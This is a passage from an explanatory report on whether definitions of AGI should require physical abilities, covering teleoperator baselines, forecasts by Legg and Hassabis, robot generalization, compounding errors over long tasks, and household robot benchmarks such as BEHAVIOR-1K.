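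In their essay, they also predict that most discerning AI researchers would not be fully convinced until a system had run a robot successfully for an extended period. Some scholars are already convinced, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who write in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that "the evidence is clear". CNA reported in September 2026 that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that AGI had arrived, and that Legg considered this premature (*DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). Such claims come from only some of the people whose judgment the prediction concerns, so they don't refute it, but they show that experts disagree about how much a body would add.

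A more modest version of the argument is still reasonable. When there is no agreed test for general intelligence, a long and varied record of performance in the real world is harder to dismiss than another exam score.

### Definitions that leave physical tasks out

Early descriptions of human-level AI often mixed mental and physical feats. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", a list quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

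In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

Mitchell's account fits the general trend, and the difficulty she describes is the one in Moravec's paradox. But her account can't be complete, because at least one influential definition of AGI left out physical tasks from the start. Morris and colleagues credit Legg and Goertzel with popularizing, from 2001, a description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do.

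Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed six principles for a good one. The third is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They say that physical ability increases a system's generality but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. Their grid of levels doesn't quite reflect this, because its "general" column covers only a "wide range of non-physical tasks."

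In the same passage they observe that physical capabilities seem to lag behind others. That may help explain why so few definitions include physical capabilities, but it isn't a reason to exclude them. Dropping whatever machines do badly would make a definition easier to meet even if the machines hadn't improved.

*Embodied Intelligence* (2025), which calls embodiment the key to general AI, uses the same six principles to evaluate the parts of an embodied system. But it shortens the third to "focusing on cognitive and metacognitive tasks", omitting the exclusion of physical tasks.

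*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory and vision. These are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

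The psychologists' model covers more than the ten domains. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of them. Five of the six appear to be smell, touch, the sense of one's own body position and movement, motor ability, and motor speed. The sixth is specialist knowledge.

Some test items still involve the physical world. One test in the speed domain measures how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. A sample common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Tan and Jaiswal use nearly the same example to show how much a verbal answer depends on unstated assumptions, since a glass may survive if it lands on a bed or is dropped in space.

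The choice of domains strongly affects the score. If the five sensory and motor abilities counted equally with the other ten, a model with no body would get zero on a third of the test. GPT-5's 57 percent would fall to 38 percent, and no such model could score above 67 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory from its adaptation to machines. Psychologists developed the theory without any verdict on AI in mind, but the people who adapt it choose the tests and the weights, and they should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose that they left out physical abilities and explain why.

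Google DeepMind's newer framework is less strict than its 2023 principles. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, of either a body or a robot, in the faculty of producing outputs. They leave out touch, smell and temperature for now because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behavior, though they note that all three could help a system that cooks. They also separate the ability to carry out an action from the ability to choose it. A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it has chosen correctly but failed to carry out the action.

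### A person paralyzed from the neck down

Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argue that requiring a body reflects a bias that people apply only to AI. They say people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes the argument, Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, so motor ability should not be a prerequisite for it.

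The example rules out any definition of general intelligence that requires a system to be able to move things now. Even a requirement to match the median person in every ability would exclude many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts. Burnell and colleagues' framework might avoid this problem, depending on how testers combine scores for motor control with those for speech, text and the other outputs in the same faculty.

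Someone paralyzed from birth is a stronger example against the necessity argument than Hawking, who could walk and use his hands until his twenties and so had years of physical experience to learn from. A person who has never been able to move can still learn that full cups spill and that ice is slippery by watching, being moved around and asking others to do things.

Defenders of embodiment can reply that seeing, turning the eyes and making requests are all forms of sensing and acting. This reply is consistent with Tan and Jaiswal's definition, but it weakens the requirement so much that a machine with a camera and a way to ask people to move things might meet it.

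A related reply in Daily Nous is that bodies matter only because general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt. This seems closer to the real issue. Feedback need not be physical, since a program that runs its own code and corrects the errors also gets feedback, though not about physical objects such as cups.

This case is less of a problem for the evidence argument. We accept that a paralyzed person is intelligent without asking them to load a dishwasher, but that is partly because they are human and we already know a lot about human minds. A conversation tells us more about a person than the same conversation would about an unfamiliar machine, so asking the machine for more evidence isn't necessarily bias.

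### An AI that directs human hands

Suppose an AI system has no robot but can see through a phone's camera and talk to the person holding it. It guides that person, who has never made coffee, through making some in an unfamiliar kitchen. This arrangement fits level 4 of the six levels of autonomy that Morris and colleagues propose, where the AI drives the interaction while the human gives feedback or performs subtasks.

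If the AI can do this reliably, it must have useful knowledge of the physical world, wherever that knowledge came from. It can recognize an unfamiliar pot, put the steps in order and notice that the filter is missing. A supporter of the necessity argument could say that the helper is temporarily the AI's body, but then any system that can give instructions has a body whenever somebody will follow them, and requiring a body no longer rules out many systems.

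For the evidence argument, it is difficult to separate the AI's contribution from the helper's. The helper chooses how hard to grip the cup, stops pouring when it is full and ignores a bad instruction. A tester could reduce the helper's contribution by telling the helper to do exactly what the AI says. The tester could also have some helpers work without the AI and others take instructions from a human expert over the same phone. If people succeed just as often without the AI, its advice added nothing. If they do as well with the AI as with the expert, the AI matches a person at the part of the job that can be done by voice.

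Directing a helper by voice tests whether an AI can choose and describe actions, but not whether it can finely control force and movement. That gap is acceptable under definitions of general intelligence that cover only cognitive tasks. Researchers who count physical control as intelligence have to test the AI by having it operate a machine, as they have begun to do with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

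### A person at the robot's controls

Suppose a robot fails to thread a needle, and a skilled person steering the same robot also fails because its fingers are too thick. The person knows how to thread a needle, so their failure doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A test therefore shouldn't count the robot's failure against its software.

This is the reason to collect a **human-teleoperator baseline**. Testers have a practiced person do the task by remote control, with the same robot, objects, camera views and time limit as the software, and then compare the two success rates. There are four possible results:

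- If the person succeeds and the software fails, the body is good enough and the software is the problem.
- If both fail, the test says little about the software. The robot's hands, its sensors or the remote controls may be inadequate.
- If both succeed, the software matches a person on that task with that body.
- If the software succeeds and the person fails, the software uses that body better than the person can, perhaps because it reacts faster.

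Most results fall between success and failure, so the size of the gaps matters. Suppose people load a dishwasher correctly every time with their own hands, operators controlling a particular robot remotely succeed 60 percent of the time, and software running the same robot succeeds 50 percent of the time. Of the 50 points between the software and people using their hands, 40 come from the robot's body and its remote controls, and only 10 from the software. Without the operators' score, a reader could easily blame the whole gap on a lack of intelligence.

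Small differences in success rate take many attempts to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent, each system needs nearly 400 attempts.

The baseline is also biased because remote operators usually can't feel what the gripper touches, may see the scene from an awkward angle and have to cope with delay. Their success rate is therefore a minimum for what the robot's body can do. Software could also use readings that the operator never gets, such as the force at each joint. A fair test would give both the same information or report the difference.

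Burnell and colleagues set the rule that people and machines should take cognitive tests under the same conditions, and the baseline extends this rule to robots. Similarly, Morris and colleagues may prefer to compare self-driving cars with people who have modern driver-assistance technology rather than people without it.

Hendrycks and colleagues left physical tasks out in order to measure the mind and not the hardware. Comparing software with a person operating the same robot comes close to doing that, which also weakens their reason. But each comparison needs a robot and a trained operator, so it costs more than a written test, and there is still a practical reason to leave such tasks out.

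### What the definition does to forecasts

A forecast for AGI depends on which kind of AGI the forecaster means, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 review of recent forecasts. The milestones in those forecasts include AI that can do all digital tasks.

Legg's forecasts are the clearest of those without a physical requirement. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg had long given minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of reaching it *before* 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent.

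At Davos in January 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said an AGI should have all human cognitive capabilities, including the highest levels of scientific and artistic creativity, as well as physical intelligence (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He said robotics was "still way off" elite athletes' control of their bodies, and he expected AGI in five to ten years, or roughly 2031 to 2036. A few months later, he put the date at about 2030, plus or minus a year.

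| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Physical tasks required? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | No | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | No | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Unclear | 2028 or 2029 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities plus physical intelligence | Yes | About 2031 to 2036 |
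| Marcus | Mid-2026 | The same as Hassabis in January | Yes | Not this decade |

The forecasts with a physical requirement are later, but the requirement may not explain most of the difference. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counted from 2028, that is 2031 to 2034, almost the same as Hassabis's January range, although Legg's definition includes no physical tasks. Requiring Einstein-level intellect may delay the date about as much as requiring an athlete's physical skill.

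Hassabis's forecasts also changed for other reasons. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks on their own. Comparing the January and October dates doesn't show how much of the change came from that progress and how much from a change in what Hassabis was forecasting. Marcus, who shares the January definition, treats the two sets of dates as a contradiction. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he similarly calls Legg's wording about typical human performance on cognitive tasks a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts.

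Physical requirements also tend to come with economic ones. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported that Legg gave AGI even odds by 2028 but thought practical deployment was "decades away", partly because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* describes a 2023 forecast that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1 percent. The forecast required human-level robots in mass quantities at under $25 an hour, so the low figure reflects manufacturing and cost as well as the difficulty of building a capable robot.

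If AGI is defined as having both cognitive and physical ability, it can't arrive before the slower of the two. The chance of having both by a given date is therefore at most the smaller of the two separate chances. Suppose that Legg's 65 percent is right and that robots have a 20 percent chance of matching ordinary people at physical tasks before 2028. The chance of AGI by then is at most 20 percent, and it could be much lower if progress in one ability does little for the other. Similarly, the date in the Metaculus question about the model Ferrari depends on whichever of its four conditions takes longest to meet.

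## When success at a task is evidence of generality

Whether or not physical tasks belong in the definition of AGI, people treat a robot's success at one as evidence of how general its software is. The strength of that evidence depends on the robot's training before the test. One robot might make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen after seeing somebody make tea, while another might need 5,000 demonstrations with the same machine, mug and counter used in the test. Only the first robot's success would be much reason to expect that it could also fry an egg.

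For a robot, generality means transfer to new objects, places, tasks and robot bodies. The less new data a robot needs for each change, the more general it is. A robot that can pick up any mug without further training but needs 500 demonstrations for every new chore generalizes across mugs but not across chores.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than its skill at any particular task. Experimenters can raise a system's skill at a task as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. Skill gained in either way does not show that the system could cope with a different task.

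Chollet gives the example of a program that stores a huge table of situations, each paired with the right action. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but adding entries would never improve its ability to handle situations unlike those in the table.

We can reasonably infer intelligence from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine that gets its skill another way. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, although it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence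 unless the task is to learn skills across a broad range of tasks.

In a similar case from robotics, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that apparently "you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works". This shows that robots can do more without touch than he expected, but it is weak evidence that they could open a lock they had never practiced on.

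Developers can also pass on what they know to a system, as a team could if it studied Wozniak's house before sending in a robot. Chollet therefore separates situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. Only the second kind rules out such help.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable for robots, since a machine that had learned a thousand chores very slowly would still be general in an ordinary and useful sense. It therefore makes sense to report both how much a robot can do and how much training each new task took.

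Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalization. *Local* generalization means handling new examples of a known task. *Broad* generalization means handling a whole category of tasks and environments, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. *Extreme* generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet cites a robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test as an example of broad generalization. This may overrate the test, since a robot trained only to make coffee could pass with something closer to local generalization.

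### Objects, places, tasks and bodies

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) divides transfer much more finely, into 22 axes. It starts from a simple job, such as "put carrot on plate", and changes one thing at a time. Each change affects what the robot sees, what the instruction means, what movement the job requires, or some combination of these.

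A change of object can be easy or hard for a robot. A plate of another color changes only the image, but replacing a carrot with a zucchini changes the image, the instruction and the grip. Moving the robot to a higher counter is a much bigger change than moving it to one of a different color. A new task might be rotating a bottle instead of picking it up, and a new body might be a different arm or gripper.

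Researchers gave three vision-language-action models 10 or 50 demonstrations of each of four simple kitchen jobs, then tested them on the original jobs and 55 variations. Across 885 trials, the models struggled with most kinds of change. They generally handled changes in appearance better than changes that required new movements, except that moving the camera caused serious trouble. They were also mostly poor at interpreting changed instructions, even though each contained a language model.

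A model that did well with one purely visual change tended to do well with others (a correlation of 0.84). The average correlation between different categories of change was only 0.02. These figures are rough, since they come from three main models and five trials per condition, but they suggest that a robot's success with new-looking objects is very weak evidence that it can follow a new instruction.

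One model averaged 48 percent on changes that affected both appearance and movement when trained on a larger mixture of data from several robots, and 22 percent when trained on a single dataset. The larger mixture did not significantly improve its results with new camera positions or unfamiliar object shapes. None of the 55 variations used a different robot body.

In practice, several things usually change at once. *Physical AI* points out that this makes it hard to identify what the robot has to adapt. If it drops a cup in a new kitchen, the cause might be the lighting, the height of the counter or the shape of the handle.

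### Levels of embodied AGI

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) combines several of these requirements in a five-level scale modeled on the levels of self-driving cars. The scale ends at embodied AGI, a system that interacts in a humanlike way and can do diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as proficiently as people.

| Level | What the robot can do | How far it must generalize |
|---|---|---|
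| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping objects | New environments |
| L2 | Jobs that it breaks into simpler actions, such as grasping and then cutting | Similar tasks, within a predefined set of skills |
| L3 | Many different kinds of task, reacting to changes as they happen | A limited range of task types; unreliable on entirely new ones |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has not seen before | Open-ended tasks, with a little human help |
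| L5 | Almost anything people need in daily life | Open-ended tasks, with no human help |

In 2025, Wang and Sun placed the best robots between L1 and L2. They thought π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, had made more progress with new environments than with new kinds of task.

A robot that could make coffee in any home but do nothing else would probably be at L2, two levels below the point where Wang and Sun speak of "true general-purpose capability". The scale doesn't record how much effort each advance took. A company could move its robot from L1 toward L3 by collecting demonstrations of more and more tasks, but that strategy stops working at L4, which requires success on tasks the robot hasn't seen.

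The top level, L5, also requires self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships, which have little to do with physical skill. A robot could do every chore in the house without being self-aware.

### Long jobs and compounding errors

Most physical milestones consist of many steps, so errors compound, as they did with the dishwasher. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

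| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99 percent success per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below half at 69 steps. To finish a 20-step job 99 percent of the time, a robot would need to succeed at about 99.95 percent of its steps, or make about one mistake in 2,000. A robot might therefore do every part of a job convincingly in separate videos and still be far from doing the whole job.

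But real steps are rarely independent, and the most important reason is that a robot may be able to notice a mistake and try again. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) works out the effect. Take a robot that succeeds on 85 percent of attempts and is right 90 percent of the time about whether it has succeeded. In 1,000 attempts:

1. It succeeds 850 times, and correctly accepts 765 of those successes.
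2. It fails 150 times, and wrongly accepts 15 of those failures.
3. It repeats the other 220 attempts.

Of the 780 results the robot accepts as successes, 765 are real, or about 98 percent. If it can make up to five attempts at each step, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 4 percent to about 67 percent. The gain depends on how accurately the robot judges its own results, and if it judged correctly only half the time, checking its work would not help.

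The calculation assumes that repeating a finished step does no harm, which is true of closing a drawer but not of filling a cup. It also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but a robot that forgets its failures may repeat them. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves a limit for this case. If a robot's first choice of method is right for 80 percent of cupboard doors, and it always repeats that choice, its chance of opening five cupboards is at most 33 percent, however many times it tries. If it remembers that pulling didn't work, it can try sliding the door instead.

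Dependence between steps can also make long jobs easier than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long chains of software commands, GPT-5.5 passed individual segments 94.9 percent of the time. If segments were independent, it would complete 20 in a row about 35 percent of the time, but the observed rate was 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which leaves out some checks on earlier segments. Another part probably comes from failures clustering, since a longer chain mainly raises the chance of including a segment the agent can't do. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes a similar effect in systems that have good and bad sessions, because a system can complete many steps in a row during a good one. A robot might likewise do well all day in a bright kitchen but badly in a dim one.

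One error can make the next more likely. A robot that puts a cup down slightly off-center may then pour coffee on the counter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports evidence consistent with this among software agents. In its simple model of error and repair, long-run success depends mainly on how often the system detects a mistake and recovers.

Because these effects work against each other, the only reliable way to find out how well a robot does a long job is to test it on that job. Recovery from mistakes is also evidence of generality, because a robot that fixes a mistake nobody showed it how to fix must have some grasp of what the task is for. A flawless run may not reveal this.

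### How much a few successes prove

If a robot's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, after *n* trials without a failure. For more than a handful of trials, this rate is about 3/*n*.

After 20 perfect trials, a robot's failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, and after 50 it could be about 6 percent. One successful video is compatible with a robot that fails 19 times out of 20. Showing that a robot completes a job at least 99 percent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

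Researchers often run few trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), for example, reports results from ten. With ten successes out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 72 to 100 percent, and with nine it is 60 to 98 percent.

Comparisons between robots are even less certain. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example involving pancakes, in which one system succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent). If every success rate was equally likely before the trials, there is still about an 11 percent chance that the second system is actually better.

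The number of trials also has to match the claim. Fifty runs in one kitchen are good evidence of how a robot performs in that kitchen, but they count as roughly one trial of whether it can work in kitchens generally.

### What broad training saves

Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested the effect of pretraining in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including in-house recordings of more than 500 tasks and public data from other robots. They then fine-tuned these models for particular tasks and compared them with models of the same design trained only on the task being tested.

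TRI's *Pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The person supervising each real trial did not know which model was in control, and the order was random. To reset the scene, that person matched the camera view to a reference image, so each model faced nearly the same arrangement. Each model had 50 trials at each real task under each set of conditions. The researchers chose hard tasks, aiming for success rates near 50 percent, because differences between models are difficult to see when they nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

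On tasks that had been part of pretraining, the fine-tuned models did better overall. Their advantage was statistically clear in only 3 of 16 simulated tasks under ordinary conditions, but in 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions from those in training. Pretraining seems to have helped most when conditions were unfamiliar.

The results for new tasks bear more directly on Chollet's idea of efficiency. In simulation, a pretrained model needed less than 30 percent as much task data to match a model trained from scratch. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a model trained from scratch on all the demonstrations never finished the task, while a pretrained model given 15 percent of them completed more of it.

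Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model did worse than the single-task models in three of eight comparisons on real robots, with no clear difference in the other five, even though it had seen the tasks before. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have held it back. In these experiments, broad training made robots easier to teach, but they still needed fine-tuning.

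Whether this counts as more efficient learning depends partly on whether the 1,700 hours of pretraining are included. They were experience too, even if very few of them involved breakfast tables. As an invented example, if a new task took 10 hours of demonstrations from scratch and 2 after pretraining, a robot would have to learn about 210 tasks before pretraining saved more hours than it used. A company with one job to automate might therefore reasonably skip pretraining, but the hours are easier to justify for a robot meant to do hundreds of jobs.

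### Estimating the cost of adaptation

Robots can also be adapted without fine-tuning. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can attempt some tasks with no new data, and others that learn in context from a single demonstration or a video. These methods generally require the robot's body and control commands to match those in pretraining. The company Generalist AI also reported that skills its Gen-1.5 model learned in context were more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

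They propose a way to estimate, before any fine-tuning, how new a situation is to a model. It applies to models that use flow matching, which start with random numbers and gradually shift them toward a sensible movement. Researchers take a few successful demonstrations from the new setting and compare the direction in which the model would shift the numbers with the direction that leads to the demonstrated movement. A large difference suggests that the model's training did not prepare it for this setting.

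Across four families of models, the scores separated settings that had been in pretraining from settings that had not. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, using 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations. The scores they had calculated beforehand were related to how each model's success rate changed with more demonstrations. They found no significant relationship for models that had already seen those settings in pretraining, which supports the idea that the scores measure novelty.

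A company can't yet use FlowEval to work out how many more demonstrations it needs. The fine-tuning tests were all in simulation, and extra demonstrations sometimes made one of the models worse. In the largest condition for that model, training collapsed in 29 percent of runs, and the analysis excluded those runs. A different way of encoding the robot's movements can also raise the disagreement, even when the task is familiar.

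A novelty score could still be useful for judging milestones. When a company reports that its robot had never seen a kitchen, outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. The score would give them a partial check on the claim, provided the company let them test the model.

### Epoch AI's five stages

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report that the research group Epoch AI published on February 10, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they considered the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, but excluded scripted or remotely controlled robots. They then assigned the task to one of five stages based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

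| Stage | What it means | Tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | 5 |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings | 3 |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role | 2 |
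| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value, at the required safety and quality | 2 |

Their main finding was that transfer is rarely shown and is the chief obstacle to wider use. Most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting. "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed," they wrote. They considered speed less important. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind if their laundry takes longer while they are out.

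The scale measures how ready robots are for use, not how general they are. Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production, largely because a warehouse can be arranged around its robots. Homes can't be arranged this way, so a household robot needs much more transfer to reach the same stage.

Some of Rivière and Denain's task descriptions require the robot to handle something new. The furniture robot, for example, must not have trained on the model it assembles, and the cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A task can therefore be rated at a low stage because its description is demanding or because the robot is weak. And because they judged the best robot for each task, the 14 verdicts cover many different machines. Nilsson's employment test also allows different machines to do different jobs.

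The clearest signs of transfer appear to be in folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, where the company Physical Intelligence reported success in homes and with items that were not in its training data.

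## Household tasks

Homes differ, and the people who live in them move things every day. Rivière and Denain point out that owners would not want to retrain a robot whenever they bought new pans, changed the duvet or rearranged the furniture. They think a household robot's range of abilities and tolerance for change matter more than its success rate at any one chore.

### Why homes are hard

Many household objects have no fixed shape. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson compares a wooden block, which rests on one of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in so many ways that a robot may never see it in quite the same position twice. Robots have still learned to fold towels. Holson explains that the chore suits them because a simple pinching grip is enough, the cameras can see how well the gripper is holding the cloth, and folding tolerates errors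 of one to three centimeters, far more than turning a key in a lock does.

Appliances also differ, so one washing machine may have a dial and another a touchscreen. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots had rarely been shown using kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. They also suspected that a new kitchen might be easier for a robot than a familiar one in an unfamiliar state, such as with a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on the plates.

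Trying again greatly improves a robot's odds on a long job, but only when the mistake can be undone. A robot can pick up a dropped sock, but it can't fix a broken glass or an overcooked egg.

After a fixable mistake, a robot may need to move differently on the second try. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. If one edge of the filter slips below the rim of the cup, pushing down may wedge it, so the robot has to lift the filter, line it up again and lower it. The researchers measured how often the robot recovered from failures in two steps that involve handling the filter. When its ordinary software simply retried, it recovered in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added component that takes account of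 what the robot has just done, it recovered in 94 and 82. The robot's body was the same, so most of the original failures to recover came from the software.

### BEHAVIOR-1K and its yearly challenge

Comparing robots fairly in real homes is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated homes. BEHAVIOR-1K, from the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab, is a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. A large survey of what people wanted robots to do for them helped its designers choose the activities, so the list isn't based only on what robots could already do.

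Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025) describes 50 simulated environments, including houses, gardens, restaurants and offices, with more than 10,000 objects. Ruohan Zhang, who co-led the project, said that making a pizza was one of the easier tasks on the list.

Each activity has a starting state, a set of objects and a list of conditions that must be true at the end. For example, putting four books in a cabinet and closing the door has five conditions. A robot that puts the books away but leaves the door open meets four of them, so it earns a **Q-score**, or partial credit, of 0.8 but has not completed the task. If more than one result is acceptable, the scoring program uses the one the robot came closest to.

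In 2025, Stanford ran a contest on 50 of the activities. Teams wrote software for a simulated robot with a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. They had 200 demonstrations of each activity. A run ended after twice the average time people took in the demonstrations.

An independent team called Robot Learning Collective won the BEHAVIOR Challenge. According to the *Challenge Leaderboard*, its software completed the full task in about 62 of 500 held-out test runs (12.4 percent), with a Q-score of 0.26. Five of the 18 entries never completed a task. The winning team reported that its software had almost solved some activities but failed others in all ten trials.

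This result seems to be the source of a widely repeated statistic. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the finding that humanoid robots fail roughly 88 percent of household tasks. If the number does come from the challenge, it is the failure rate of the best entry in a November 2025 contest that used a simulated robot on wheels, not a measurement of humanoids in people's homes.

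The figure was also out of date by November 2026, when the organizers announced the results of the second contest. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 activities in seven simulated houses, up from three, and supplied 20,000 demonstrations lasting about 1,950 hours. The time limit fell to 1.5 times the human average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2 percent of the full tasks, with a Q-score of 0.683. A team of the same name, from Huawei, had finished fourth in 2025 with 7.6 percent.

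He and colleagues finished second with 41.2 percent. Their results suggest that the improvement did not come from easier tasks. On the original 50 activities, they completed 38.1 percent of the public test runs, against 11.2 percent for the 2025 winner, even though their robot had less time. Success still varied widely between activities. Their system made microwave popcorn nearly every time but never managed to make a pizza.

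The contest tests how well a system learns known jobs, which in Chollet's terms is mostly local generalization. Teams had about 19.5 hours of demonstrations for every activity, recorded in the same simulated houses as the tests, and the tests mainly changed the starting arrangement. In addition, He and colleagues trained extra components for 17 groups of activities, and others for picking up, placing, opening and closing. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 37 percent in a smaller test that its users ran themselves.

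Partial or selected results can make a system look much better than it is. The system built by He and colleagues averaged 40.9 percent on the public test runs. Taking the best result that any version of the system achieved on each run would raise the score to 79.5 percent, which they present as an optimistic upper bound. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's 2026 rules ban entries assembled this way, and the organizers rank the leading teams on hidden tests. The Shanghai team's software completed 45.4 percent of the public runs but only 32.0 percent of the hidden ones, though the two figures may come from different versions.

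### RobotAgentBench

A contestant in the BEHAVIOR Challenge is told which job to do, but a robot in a home may have to notice that something needs doing. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), published on October 27, aims to test this as well.

One household benchmark simulates a room from a real home in 50 layouts, which differ in floor plan, furniture and decoration. It has 90 basic tasks, which combine into 18 short jobs, such as moving a hat from the sofa to a coat rack, and 8 long ones, such as tidying the whole sofa area. In four further scenarios, the robot has to prepare dinner, host guests, get the home ready for people to leave, or tidy a room, and must work out the tasks itself.

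Mao and colleagues also score five abilities separately:

- *Task discovery*: the robot explores the home and finds the objects that need attention. It only has to touch them.
- *Context reasoning*: it chooses the right object from indirect information, such as a drink that suits someone's preferences. Again, touching the object is enough.
- *Manipulation*: it carries out the short and long jobs from explicit instructions.
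- *Failure recovery*: it starts just after something has gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or a knocked-over object.
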